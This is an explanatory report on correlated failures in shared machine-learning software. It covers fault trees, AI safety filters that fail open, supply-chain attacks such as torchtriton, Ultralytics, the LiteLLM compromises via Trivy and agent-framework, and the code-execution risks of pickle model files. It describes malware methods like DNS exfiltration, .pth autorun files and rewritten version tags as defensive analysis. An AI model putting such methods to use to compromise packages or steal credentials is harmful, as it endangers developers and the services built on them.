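# Bugs and compromises in shared machine-learning software as correlated failures

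## What is a common-cause failure, and which software do AI systems share?

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components because of one shared cause. Reliability engineers use the idea for machines that have backups. A second emergency pump protects a plant well against a worn bearing in the first, but poorly against a flood in the room where both pumps stand. AI systems with different owners and purposes can also fail from a shared cause, because unrelated companies install the same open-source packages and run their models through the same compilers. A bug in one of these programs can affect every system that uses it. In March 2023, for instance, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations, although nothing was wrong with the model itself.

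Nuclear engineers have studied such failures closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes in its guidance on grading plant deficiencies that an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to a deficiency's significance for risk. A technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, *On the definition of common-cause failures*, reports that these events have occurred in nearly all complex systems that use redundancy, meaning spare components that do the same job. The note adds that the field has no standard definition and that the term "means different things to different people". The definition above is narrow because it excludes failures caused by other failures.

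### Fault trees and the multiplication of probabilities

Engineers use a fault tree to diagram the combinations of smaller failures that can produce an unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst identifies the immediate causes of the top event, then the immediate causes of each of those, until reaching basic events, which the analysis does not break down further. Gates join the branches. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the gate's inputs occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) illustrates the AND gate with a spacecraft's electrical supply, which fails only if both fuel cells fail and the battery does too.

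Suppose that each of these three power sources fails on one flight in a hundred. If the failures are independent, so that the loss of one source makes the loss of another neither more nor less likely, the analyst may multiply: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 is one in a million. The general rule, which holds whether or not the failures are independent, is longer:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

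The short multiplication is valid only when "B given A" has the same probability as B alone, and likewise for C. If the cables of all three sources run through one duct, and a fire destroys that duct on one flight in a thousand, the chance of losing all power is at least one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the first estimate. Adding a fourth source with its cable in the same duct would hardly change this chance.

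NASA therefore requires analysts to write any dependency that affects the system's logic into the events that enter an AND gate, so that the second input reads "B, given that A has occurred". Analysts must also extend a branch further down wherever they cannot show that an event is independent, for example where two systems draw on the same power or control signal. Another example in the handbook shows why. Unit A sends a signal to units B and C, either of which can trigger unit D, which passes the signal on to E. B and C appear to back each other up, but each produces no output if it breaks or if A sends it nothing, so A sits at the bottom of both branches. The pair B and C is one minimal cut set (a smallest set of basic events that suffices for the top event), and A alone is another.

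An analyst who stops at "B fails" and "C fails" never finds A, the cause they share. The equivalent mistake with an AI system is to write "filter fails" in a box without asking what the filter runs on.

### Common causes, cascades and attacks

A cascade can look much like a common-cause failure on a chart of outages. In a cascade, one component's failure overloads or breaks the next. For example, a server stops, its users' requests move to the remaining servers, and the busiest of those stops as well. If the first component had kept working, the others would have survived in a cascade but still failed in a common-cause failure. Spare capacity and limits on retries stop a cascade, but a spare server doesn't help against a bug that it also has. Incidents can mix the two, as when a bug crashes half the servers and users' repeated attempts overload the rest.

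The shared cause can be accidental or deliberate. A latent defect is a bug that has no visible effect until some condition triggers it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one. A change to the company's own code triggered an older compiler bug, which gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software they install from a trusted source. The maintainers of PyTorch, a library that much AI software runs on, warned at the end of 2022 that people who had installed its daily test builds over the preceding days had also received a malicious package.

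Past failure rates are some help in estimating the probability of an accidental failure, but much less help in estimating that of an attack. Systems with the same latent defect fail together only to the extent that they meet the same trigger, and ordinary differences in settings and workload spread the failures out. An attacker chooses the trigger, and can pick one that activates everywhere on the same day or one that stays inactive during testing.

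### One request, layer by layer

The machine-learning software stack consists of the software layers between hardware and user that train, store, load and run a model. We can see which parts of it AI systems share by following one question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, from a phone to a chatbot and back.

The question first reaches a gateway, a program that checks who is asking and passes the request to a suitable server. All of a provider's customers may use the same gateway, and companies that build on other firms' models can install a ready-made one such as LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* describes filters from Aim Security, Airia, Akto and other vendors that plug into the gateway. A company that buys filters from three vendors for variety may still call all three through one program.

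A cache stores recent results so that a system doesn't have to do the same work twice. A chatbot can have several. One might hold account details and lists of conversations, while another keeps the model's intermediate calculations for the opening of a text, so they can be reused when another request opens the same way. A cache usually saves work by serving many users from one store. The library that connects other programs to the cache is often open-source, and unrelated services install the same one.

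An input filter, usually a smaller model that classifies text as acceptable or harmful, then checks the question. LiteLLM lets an operator run this filter before the call to the main model or alongside it. If they run together, the gateway holds the answer back until the check is complete, according to LiteLLM. The Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, uses the same ensemble of classification models to check both the prompt and the reply, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. A Microsoft guide for developers still described it that way in 2026.

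The serving engine is the program that loads a trained model and answers requests with it. It splits the question into tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one. It holds the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds (billions of them in a large model). It also groups different users' requests into batches so that the chips can work on many at once. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines, and rival companies that run freely downloadable models on their own machines often use the same one. Filters are models too, so an operator may well run them on the engine that runs the chatbot.

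The engine runs on a framework, a library of the mathematical operations from which programmers build models. vLLM runs on PyTorch. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts both, along with Ray and DeepSpeed, two tools for spreading work over many machines, and Safetensors, a format for storing weights. Using these five projects together can make them fail together, though sharing a host does not, and a single AI service may well depend on several of them.

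A compiler turns the framework's operations into instructions for a particular kind of chip, and people who use the same chip tend to use the same compiler. Google's XLA does this for its TPU chips. Anthropic serves Claude on TPUs, NVIDIA's chips and Amazon's Trainium, so a fault in the TPU compiler affects only some Claude users.

The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the engine adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Providers usually exclude the least likely tokens first. Anthropic keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The model is too large for one chip, so even sorting the probabilities requires coordinating many chips. A fault in this step causes a silent failure, meaning plausible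 but wrong output with no error message.

Finally, an output filter checks the reply, and the gateway sends it back to the phone. These steps can share software. If the input filter, the chat model and the output filter all run on one engine, the request passes through the same engine, framework and compiler three times.

### Four places where failures can be linked

A chatbot might have three safeguards that all run on one serving engine: an input filter, a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter. The top event is a harmful answer that reaches a user. The obvious fault tree puts the three safeguards under an AND gate, because the answer gets through only if the input filter misses the request, the model complies and the output filter misses the reply. Multiplying the three failure rates assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but the shared engine connects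 them.

Failures can also be linked among the users of one provider. If each of a thousand users has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bad answer on a given day, and the failures are independent, about ten users get a bad answer each day. A shared fault that affects every user one day in a hundred produces the same average, but all thousand bad answers come on the same day and the other ninety-nine days have none. A risk estimate that reports only the average would be the same in both cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator or an insurer.

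Correlated failures among providers also make a backup supplier less useful. A hospital that can switch from one company's chatbot to another's is protected against a fault in the first company's own code. It is much less protected against a bug in an engine if both companies run the same version, or against a poisoned package that both installed that week. Outsiders can seldom tell how much software the companies share, because the largest developers keep much of their serving software private.

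Finally, failures can be correlated across one user's successive requests. People often check a chatbot's answer by asking again, and some programs automatically ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. This helps if errors are independent between attempts. But Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong type of server, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. Matching answers from that server add little evidence beyond the first.

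### Failing closed and failing open

Many shared failures do not make anyone less safe. When a safeguard breaks, the system around it can fail closed, giving the user no answer, or fail open, giving the user an answer without the safeguard. The choice is often a single line in a settings file, and software makers set different defaults. According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, the gateway returns an error by default if it cannot reach the filter. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* also lists blocking as the default for a filter from Palo Alto Networks, but LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* lists failing open as the default for a third filter on the same gateway.

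Microsoft's filter also failed open, according to the company's October 2024 documentation. If the filtering system was down or too slow, a request would "still complete without content filtering". The reply had the usual success code and included a note that filtering had not run. A customer's program that checked only the code would have treated the unfiltered reply as a normal one.

NASA advises a separate tree for each kind of loss, and notes that a crewed launcher would have different trees for loss of the vehicle, loss of the crew and loss of the mission. A chatbot needs at least two, one for "no answer" and one for "harmful answer", and the same software fault can weigh heavily in one and hardly at all in the other. (Where somebody depends on the answer, silence does harm as well, but it is a different harm with a different probability.)

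In the chatbot with three safeguards, a complete crash of the engine stops both filters and the model. Unless a cache returns a response, the user sees an error message, whether the filters fail open or closed. A partial crash is worse if it stops the filters but not the model and both filters fail open, because the model's training to refuse is then the only safeguard left. A single filter that fails closed would stop the request, since a request has to pass both. In a silent failure, the engine keeps running but corrupts the output of all three safeguards. No setting helps there, because the gateway can't detect that a filter has failed when it wrongly returns "acceptable".

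## How does one compromised package reach many AI systems?

Most AI software written in Python gets its packages through pip, the standard installer. When a developer types a package's name, pip looks for it on an index, usually the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public server to which anyone can upload. Unless someone has fixed a version number, pip takes the newest release that the stated requirements allow. It does the same for the package's dependencies (other packages it needs to run) and for their dependencies. A company that installs one tool for building chatbots can end up with dozens of packages that nobody there chose, each with its own maintainers and publishing password.

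Build systems, the servers that automatically test and assemble software, make a supply-chain compromise spread faster. Many reinstall everything from scratch whenever a programmer changes the code, so a compromised release may run on thousands of machines within an hour.

### One name on two indexes

PyTorch's maintainers publish stable releases a few times a year and an experimental "nightly" build every day. In December 2022 the nightly builds for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which held a copy of Triton, a compiler for code that runs on graphics chips. The maintainers kept torchtriton on their own index but had not registered the name on the public index PyPI, and a stranger uploaded a package there under the same name. According to PyTorch, pip gives PyPI precedence over other indexes, so anyone who used pip to install a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December could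 get the stranger's package.

Security engineers call this dependency confusion. The attacker needs only the name of a package that the project keeps outside the public index, not a stolen password or a flaw in the project's code. Anyone can read that name in an open-source project.

Most PyTorch users were never at risk, because neither the stable releases nor the nightly builds for systems other than Linux installed torchtriton. On the Linux machines that received the package, the malicious program started only when other code imported Triton. Installing a package copies its files to the disk, whereas importing it loads them into a running program. PyTorch did not import Triton by default, so someone who trained an ordinary model on a nightly build may never have run the malware.

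Where it did run, it collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep passwords. It also copied the user's SSH keys (the files that let one computer log in to another) and up to a thousand files smaller than about 100 kilobytes from the home folder. It sent all this out disguised as DNS queries, which turn a site's name into a numerical address and which company networks seldom block.

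The maintainers learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, five days after the exposure began by their later account. They withdrew the nightly builds that needed torchtriton, renamed the dependency, and put a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. A person who claimed to be the uploader later said that this was security research into which companies were vulnerable, and that the data had been deleted. Outsiders cannot check the deletion, and the explanation fits the program's behavior badly, because a machine's name is enough to show that a company is vulnerable and the program also took private keys.

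### A fix with the same infection

Ultralytics makes popular image-recognition models and distributes them in a package of the same name. In December 2024 attackers published four malicious releases of it on PyPI (8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46). They contained a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's processor to earn coins for the attacker.

The attack had two phases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* traces the first to a cache, a store of files saved from one build to speed up the next. Ultralytics built its releases on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically, and the attackers got their own code into the files those scripts saved. The malicious code entered the package only during the build, so a reviewer reading the project's public source code would have found nothing wrong.

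The maintainers meant version 8.3.42 to be the clean replacement for 8.3.41, but it was infected too because they built it with the same scripts while the cache was still contaminated. Users who upgraded promptly on hearing of the attack installed the miner again.

In the second phase, the attackers used an API token, a long password that lets a program upload to PyPI. Ultralytics had already adopted a safer method called Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from one named build script and gives it a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent password to steal. But the build scripts could still access an old token that nobody had revoked. PyPI allows both methods at once because some publishing platforms don't support the newer one.

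Trusted Publishing also produces attestations, signed public records that connect a file to the script and source code behind it. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations, so investigators could tell that the bad code had entered through the source repository or the build. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had none, and the repository showed no matching activity, which suggested a stolen token.

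The attestations did not protect users during installation. The one on 8.3.41 was accurate, since the project's own script had built that file, but it did not show that the contents were safe. The missing attestation on 8.3.45 would have been a useful warning if installers had checked for it. PyPI expects tools to start recording where a package's releases normally come from, which would make a missing attestation visible at installation. Such tools would catch an upload made with a stolen token but would still accept a release from a contaminated build.

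### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on the LiteLLM gateway began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many build systems run it automatically. On 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also compromised 75 of the 76 tags on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions. A tag is a label, typically a version number, that marks one state of a project's code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers rewrote the tags to point at the malicious release. Build scripts that requested an old, trusted version by its tag then received the malicious one.

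LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further weaknesses that allowed the compromised scanner to lead to a compromised gateway. Every step of the build shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing releases were stored there permanently. Trivy could therefore read those passwords, although it didn't need them.

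At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's build system, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module, which acts as a gateway, and that the attackers added a .pth file in 1.82.8. Python reads .pth files every time it starts and executes some of the lines in them, so the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever anyone started a Python program on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

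The code searched for cloud and database passwords, SSH keys, and the tokens used to control server clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack because his computer ran out of memory. The malware started a new Python process, which read the .pth file and started another, and so on until the machine stopped responding. Trend Micro, a security company, argues that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. That may be too pessimistic, because when attackers hijacked a Microsoft package the following November, PyPI quarantined the first bad release after about half an hour even though the malware caused no such crash. But by then the LiteLLM attack had put many more people on the lookout, so the comparison does not settle what would have happened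 in March.

### Exposure and its arithmetic

Published accounts put LiteLLM's exposure at between 40 minutes and about three hours. The 40-minute figure comes from LiteLLM's own *Security Update* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first complaint and 1 hour 12 minutes from then to the quarantine (the parts fall a minute short because of rounding).

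PyPI's figure is more reliable. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its timeline puts the first complaint after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. LiteLLM published its estimate within days of the attack and warned that details might change. It also said that anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC might be affected, which would be odd if the files were gone by 11:20.

Willison (2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk used PyPI's public download data to find 46,996 downloads of the two compromised versions of LiteLLM in a 46-minute window. PyPI counted over 119,000 in total. If all of those had happened within 46 minutes, the rate would have been about 2,600 a minute, well above the roughly 1,700 a minute that PyPI estimates as normal for all versions of LiteLLM together.

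Without these counts an analyst would have to multiply the download rate by the time. Trend Micro gives 3,408,615 downloads for a single day around the attack. At a steady 3.4 million a day:

downloads = 3,400,000 × minutes available ÷ 1,440

| Window | Length | Downloads by the formula | Downloads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's statement | 40 min | 94,000 | no count |
| Hnyk's analysis | 46 min | 109,000 | 46,996 |
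| PyPI's timeline | 2 h 32 min | 359,000 | over 119,000 |
| Longest estimate | 3 h | 425,000 | no count |

The formula's estimate is two to three times too high, mainly because it treats every download as a download of the newest version. Many users pin LiteLLM, telling pip to install one particular version, so they kept getting older, clean releases. PyPI works backwards from the gap and estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installations took the newest version, assuming 15 to 20 million downloads a week. Trend Micro's higher download rate would put the share at about a third. Either way, a very large group of unrelated users had in effect let LiteLLM's publisher choose when their software would change, all at the same moment.

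Even an exact download count would overstate the number of victims, because a build system may fetch the same package fifty times in a morning, each time for a temporary machine that disappears when the job is done, and 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never imported the gateway. The count would also miss some machines, because a company may download a package once to an internal server, or build it into a container image (a ready-to-run bundle of software), and copy it to hundreds of machines without downloading it from PyPI again. The 94,000 to 425,000 range is therefore an upper bound on downloads from PyPI, as long as traffic that morning was about average, but not on infected machines.

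Many of those exposed had not installed LiteLLM directly. The company warned that other tools, such as frameworks for building AI agents, could install the compromised versions, and Hnyk found that 88 percent of the packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements that allowed them. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its requirements list named exact versions. Customers of the company's hosted service and people who had installed the program from the source code on GitHub were also unaffected.

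### Victims

Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI developers, was the first organization to publicly acknowledge that the campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. One compromised gateway thus put at risk a supplier shared by competing AI developers. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), a machine-written incident-database summary that does not represent the OECD's official view.

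The scale of the theft is uncertain. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately respond when The Record asked about the claim. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* adds that nobody had explained how Lapsus$ got data from an attack that investigators attribute to TeamPCP. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. That is plausible given 119,000 downloads, but Mercor has an interest in appearing to be one of many victims, and no public list of victims is nearly that long.

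Stolen passwords cause a different kind of correlated failure from a crash. Most victims' AI services worked as usual on the day of the attack, but the same group now held all their passwords and could decide when to use them. A company might lose money that week, a year later, or never if it changed its passwords in time. Statistics on simultaneous outages will miss most of this harm.

PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from developers' machines and use them to infect more packages, whose users then lose their own tokens. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, traces the campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM. Three days after LiteLLM, it reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, whose bad releases stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. In fault-tree terms, the spread from Trivy to LiteLLM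 to Mercor is a cascade, because each break-in gave the attackers the means for the next. Each step is also a common-cause failure, because one release hit everyone who installed it. An analyst who models only LiteLLM's own security would leave out Trivy, the scanner where the campaign started.

### The compromises that followed

Attackers compromised machine-learning packages at least five more times between April and November 2026. In April, three versions of xinference, a program for serving models, were infected. The security company JFrog linked the attack to TeamPCP, but the group denied it and blamed an imitator, according to NewMaxx (2026), in *xinference PyPI Compromise, What to Do If You Installed It*. On 30 April, attackers took over a publisher's account and uploaded two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular tool for training models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning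 Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes a payload that stole developers' passwords and then published infected versions of packages. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, notes that neither version had a matching release on GitHub, much as with the second pair of Ultralytics releases.

In May, a single campaign infected more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the official package for connecting to the models of the French company Mistral. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models, but the attack did not affect it because its developers had written their own connection code instead of installing Mistral's package.

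LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October. After the March attack, the company had separated the steps of its build system, moved to Trusted Publishing and begun signing its container images. It said its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. The company said that day that the attackers had had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", though it later withdrew parts of its early account as inaccurate. A fault tree would show submission and approval as two separate obstacles under an AND gate, but stolen tokens could get past both.

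ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*, a Japanese report on an analysis by GMO Flatt Security, describes how the October malware ran every time Python started and stole passwords from browsers, cloud accounts and AI coding tools. The malware queried LiteLLM's database for the keys the gateway uses to connect to model providers. A business that pays for a second provider as a backup, but reaches both through one gateway, could therefore lose both keys at once. The malware also had a back door that checked a file on GitHub for instructions every hour, letting the attacker run new code on all the infected machines at roughly the same time.

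On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Both kept a dependency on the genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally while code that stole credentials ran alongside it. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes, and two minutes later the attacker uploaded another. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual 6,900 a day. The attack used the same method as the LiteLLM attack, but the correlated failure was hundreds of times smaller because fewer people used the package and PyPI acted sooner.

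### Controls and where they stop

The simplest remedy for dependency confusion is to register the package's name on the public index, as the PyTorch maintainers did when they placed a dummy package on PyPI. This takes almost no effort, but a company has to do it for every internal package, including future ones.

Version pinning protects people who would otherwise install the newest release by default, and it kept LiteLLM's container users safe in March. It fails when somebody can change what a version label refers to, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags. Some labels are also meant to be updated to point to newer releases. In October the malware also went out in LiteLLM's container images under the tags "latest" and "main-stable", though users might reasonably have taken "main-stable" to be a cautious choice. This account comes from *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) by Tetrate, which sells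 a competing gateway.

A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, closes this gap because practically any change to the file gives a different code. PyPI advises developers to keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package in an application, including indirect dependencies, so that the installer refuses a file that doesn't match. It warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions. Checking hashes would have blocked a substituted copy of Trivy or torchtriton for anyone who had already recorded the hash of the genuine one. But a hash doesn't show whether the recorded file was safe, so a developer who made a lock file during the two and a half hours when LiteLLM was compromised would have locked in the malware.

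Waiting periods deal with that case by having the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days, in the hope that someone finds the problem first. Three days looks generous for the attacks here, since the bad versions of LiteLLM, telnyx and agent-framework were all gone within four hours. GMO Flatt Security, which sells a filter with a three-day delay, says none of its users were harmed in October. That is a vendor's claim, but an unsurprising one. A delay suits the torchtriton case less well. That package was available for about five days, so anyone who installed a nightly build in the last two would have got it despite the delay. People also install nightly builds to get the newest code, which a delay would withhold.

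Waiting a few days to install new releases protects users only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. McMahon found LiteLLM's because it crashed his computer, but if every user had waited three days, his computer would have crashed on the same day as everyone else's. Companies that scan new packages as they appear can find malware during the wait. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that three of them, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught the agent-framework releases. However, scanners can miss a payload that stays inactive until a later date, and an attacker who knows that most companies wait three days can set it for the fourth. If companies waited for different lengths of time, they would at least not all be hit on the same day.

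Trusted Publishing removes the permanent password that the attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. It would have made the theft through Trivy much less useful, because the stolen credential would have expired. The Ultralytics case shows that old tokens must be removed too. LiteLLM's experience in October shows that once the build system itself is compromised, a signature confirms only that the malware came from the expected place. Comparing the package with its source code would have helped in that case, because GMO Flatt Security found three files in the published package that were missing from the public code for the same version. LiteLLM's staff had run this check on older releases after the March attack.

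PyPI can quarantine a release, making it unavailable during an investigation. It can now do this automatically when trusted reporters flag a package, as happened with telnyx. Quarantine limits new infections but doesn't clean up existing ones. In November it also didn't stop the attacker from publishing, so a second bad version appeared two minutes after the first was gone.

Since every one of these controls can fail, it makes sense to limit what a bad package can steal. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises businesses to install from an internal copy of approved packages and to delete each build machine after its job. He would also have credentials expire within the hour and block connections to unapproved addresses. His reasoning is that a build system able to request new access tokens from a cloud provider is itself a credential, so changing the stored passwords is not enough.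 The agent-framework malware attempted such requests, and StepSecurity warned that tokens already issued would survive a change of passwords. (The block on connections would have to cover DNS, or the torchtriton method would still work.)

### The cost of slower updates

Waiting to install new releases can keep out malware, but it also delays repairs. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw that could let strangers read its database by sending crafted text in place of an access key. Penligent, citing the security company Sysdig, reports that attacks began about 36 hours after the warning reached the main vulnerability lists. A user with a strict three-day delay could have been unprotected for a day and a half, or perhaps less, because the delay starts when a repair is released and LiteLLM released this one before publishing the warning.

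PyPI's answer is to exempt security fixes from the delay. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do this by default for updates that fix a known flaw. The exemption works only if someone has publicly identified the release as a fix. LiteLLM's maintainers now worry about this disclosure too, because they think an attacker with AI tools can read a published fix and work out the flaw before most users have upgraded. They announced a private channel that will distribute fixes for the worst flaws before they are published. This gives organizations on the channel more time to upgrade but leaves everyone else exposed for longer without knowing it.

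Pinning has a similar drawback. In March, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later verified release once it had announced one. In April, it disclosed a database flaw present in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so users who had stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but still had the flaw.

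## How can loading a model file or a message expose many servers to the same flaw?

Pickle, a format Python programmers have long used to save models, lets a file run code on the computer that opens it. People expect a package to run code when they install it, but they may not expect this of a model file, which consists mostly of numbers. Several serving engines also used pickle for messages between their own processes. A company could therefore avoid every poisoned package and still lose control of its servers by opening a file or receiving a message.

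### Files that contain instructions

Serialization turns an object in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes that can be saved to disk or sent to another machine. The program that reads the bytes then rebuilds the object. Developers serialize a model because training leaves its weights in the memory of one group of machines, and they have to move the weights to the servers that will answer users.

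Some serialization formats describe an object, while others, such as pickle, give instructions for rebuilding it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Python reads a pickle file one instruction at a time and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack, a pile from which it takes the topmost item first. Most instructions are harmless, such as adding an item to a list. But some import a function from elsewhere on the machine, some call that function with inputs from the file, and some change objects that existed before the file was opened. Pickle needs these instructions because a Python object can be almost anything, and sometimes only the object's own code can rebuild it.

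Whoever creates a file can therefore make Python call a function that has nothing to do with models, such as one that runs operating-system commands. This happens during loading, before the user has a model to test. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security researchers have publicized the danger since 2011. Researchers have since found files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that stole passwords or gave a stranger remote control of the computer that loaded them.

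People still use pickle because it is convenient, and PyTorch uses it by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved model is a ZIP archive that normally holds the weights in separate entries, while the pickled part records how to put them together. An ordinary model therefore needs few of pickle's capabilities.

In 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format for model files that contain no code to execute. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes the layout. The file begins with the size of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name and data type of each array in a plain-text format called JSON. The rest of the file is numbers. Developers can't store the model's architecture or any custom objects in the file, so the program must get these from somewhere else.

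Safetensors stops a file from running code, but it can't stop somebody from sharing weights that make a model behave badly. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, and a program that opens the old file isn't protected.

### How many public models still use pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face model repositories, each with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 44.9 percent. The repositories that offered only pickle files together had more than 400 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues later examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, with a similar download threshold, and found pickle files in only 9.3 percent.

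The two figures aren't evidence that pickle's share fell by four-fifths in a year, because Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of every age, whereas Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. The earlier team also judged each file by its extension, while the later team checked doubtful files, but this explains little of the gap because the checks removed only 580 of 10,125 suspected files. Most likely, people who publish new models mostly choose other formats, while many older models remain in use unchanged. The new pickle files include models from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month.

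Download counts overstate the number of separate users here, as they did for LiteLLM, but a single download can end up on many machines. An operator that runs a model on two hundred servers loads the same file on all of them, often within minutes of each other, so a malicious file would reach the spare servers too.

### PyTorch's restricted mode

PyTorch 1.13, released in November 2022, added a weights_only setting to torch.load, the function that opens saved models. When the setting is on, PyTorch uses its own stricter pickle reader, which can't import anything while it works and calls only a short allowlist of functions needed to rebuild arrays and a few simple types. If a file needs anything else, loading stops with an error. The developers left the setting off by default, as they explained in PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, so it protected only people who knew to turn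 it on.

Two years later, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the setting would be on by default from version 2.6. That version was released on 29 January 2025, according to the newsletter *Weekly Project News*. The announcement mentioned an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who had sabotaged the training of large models by hiding code in checkpoints, the copies of a model that a training program saves as it runs. Those files came from inside the company, so a rule of opening only files from trusted sources would not have excluded them.

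The restricted mode rejects many harmless files. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4 percent had at least one file that the mode would reject. In a separate loading test, the mode blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. All 95 came from four libraries: flair (text analysis), PyAnnote (speech processing), and two generations of the YOLO image-recognition software from Ultralytics, the company whose package attackers infected in December 2024. The mode rejected every model tested from those libraries.

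Users of such a library can't keep both the library and the safeguard. The maintainers of flair switched the restriction off for their users inside the library's own loading code. PyTorch's error message also tells people that loading will probably succeed with the restriction off, though it warns them to do this only if they trust the file's source. The mode refuses to load a file when its checks fail, which gives people a reason to turn it off. When a library's maintainers do so, all of that library's users lose the protection together.

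### When the restricted mode failed

PyTorch's documentation described loading with weights_only as safe. On 18 April 2025, the project published a finding by the researcher Ji'an Zhou that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on (CVE-2025-32434). The function torch.load could pass a file to another of the library's loaders, where the setting's allowlist did not apply. PyTorch's developers had assumed that the restriction covered every way torch.load could open a file.

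OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. The repaired version, 2.6.0, had been available for eleven weeks when the warning appeared, so anyone who had upgraded promptly was already safe. The flaw did not add to the risk for people who had never used the restricted mode, since ordinary pickle had always left them exposed. The warning mattered most to careful users of older versions, who had followed the documentation and believed they could safely open files from strangers.

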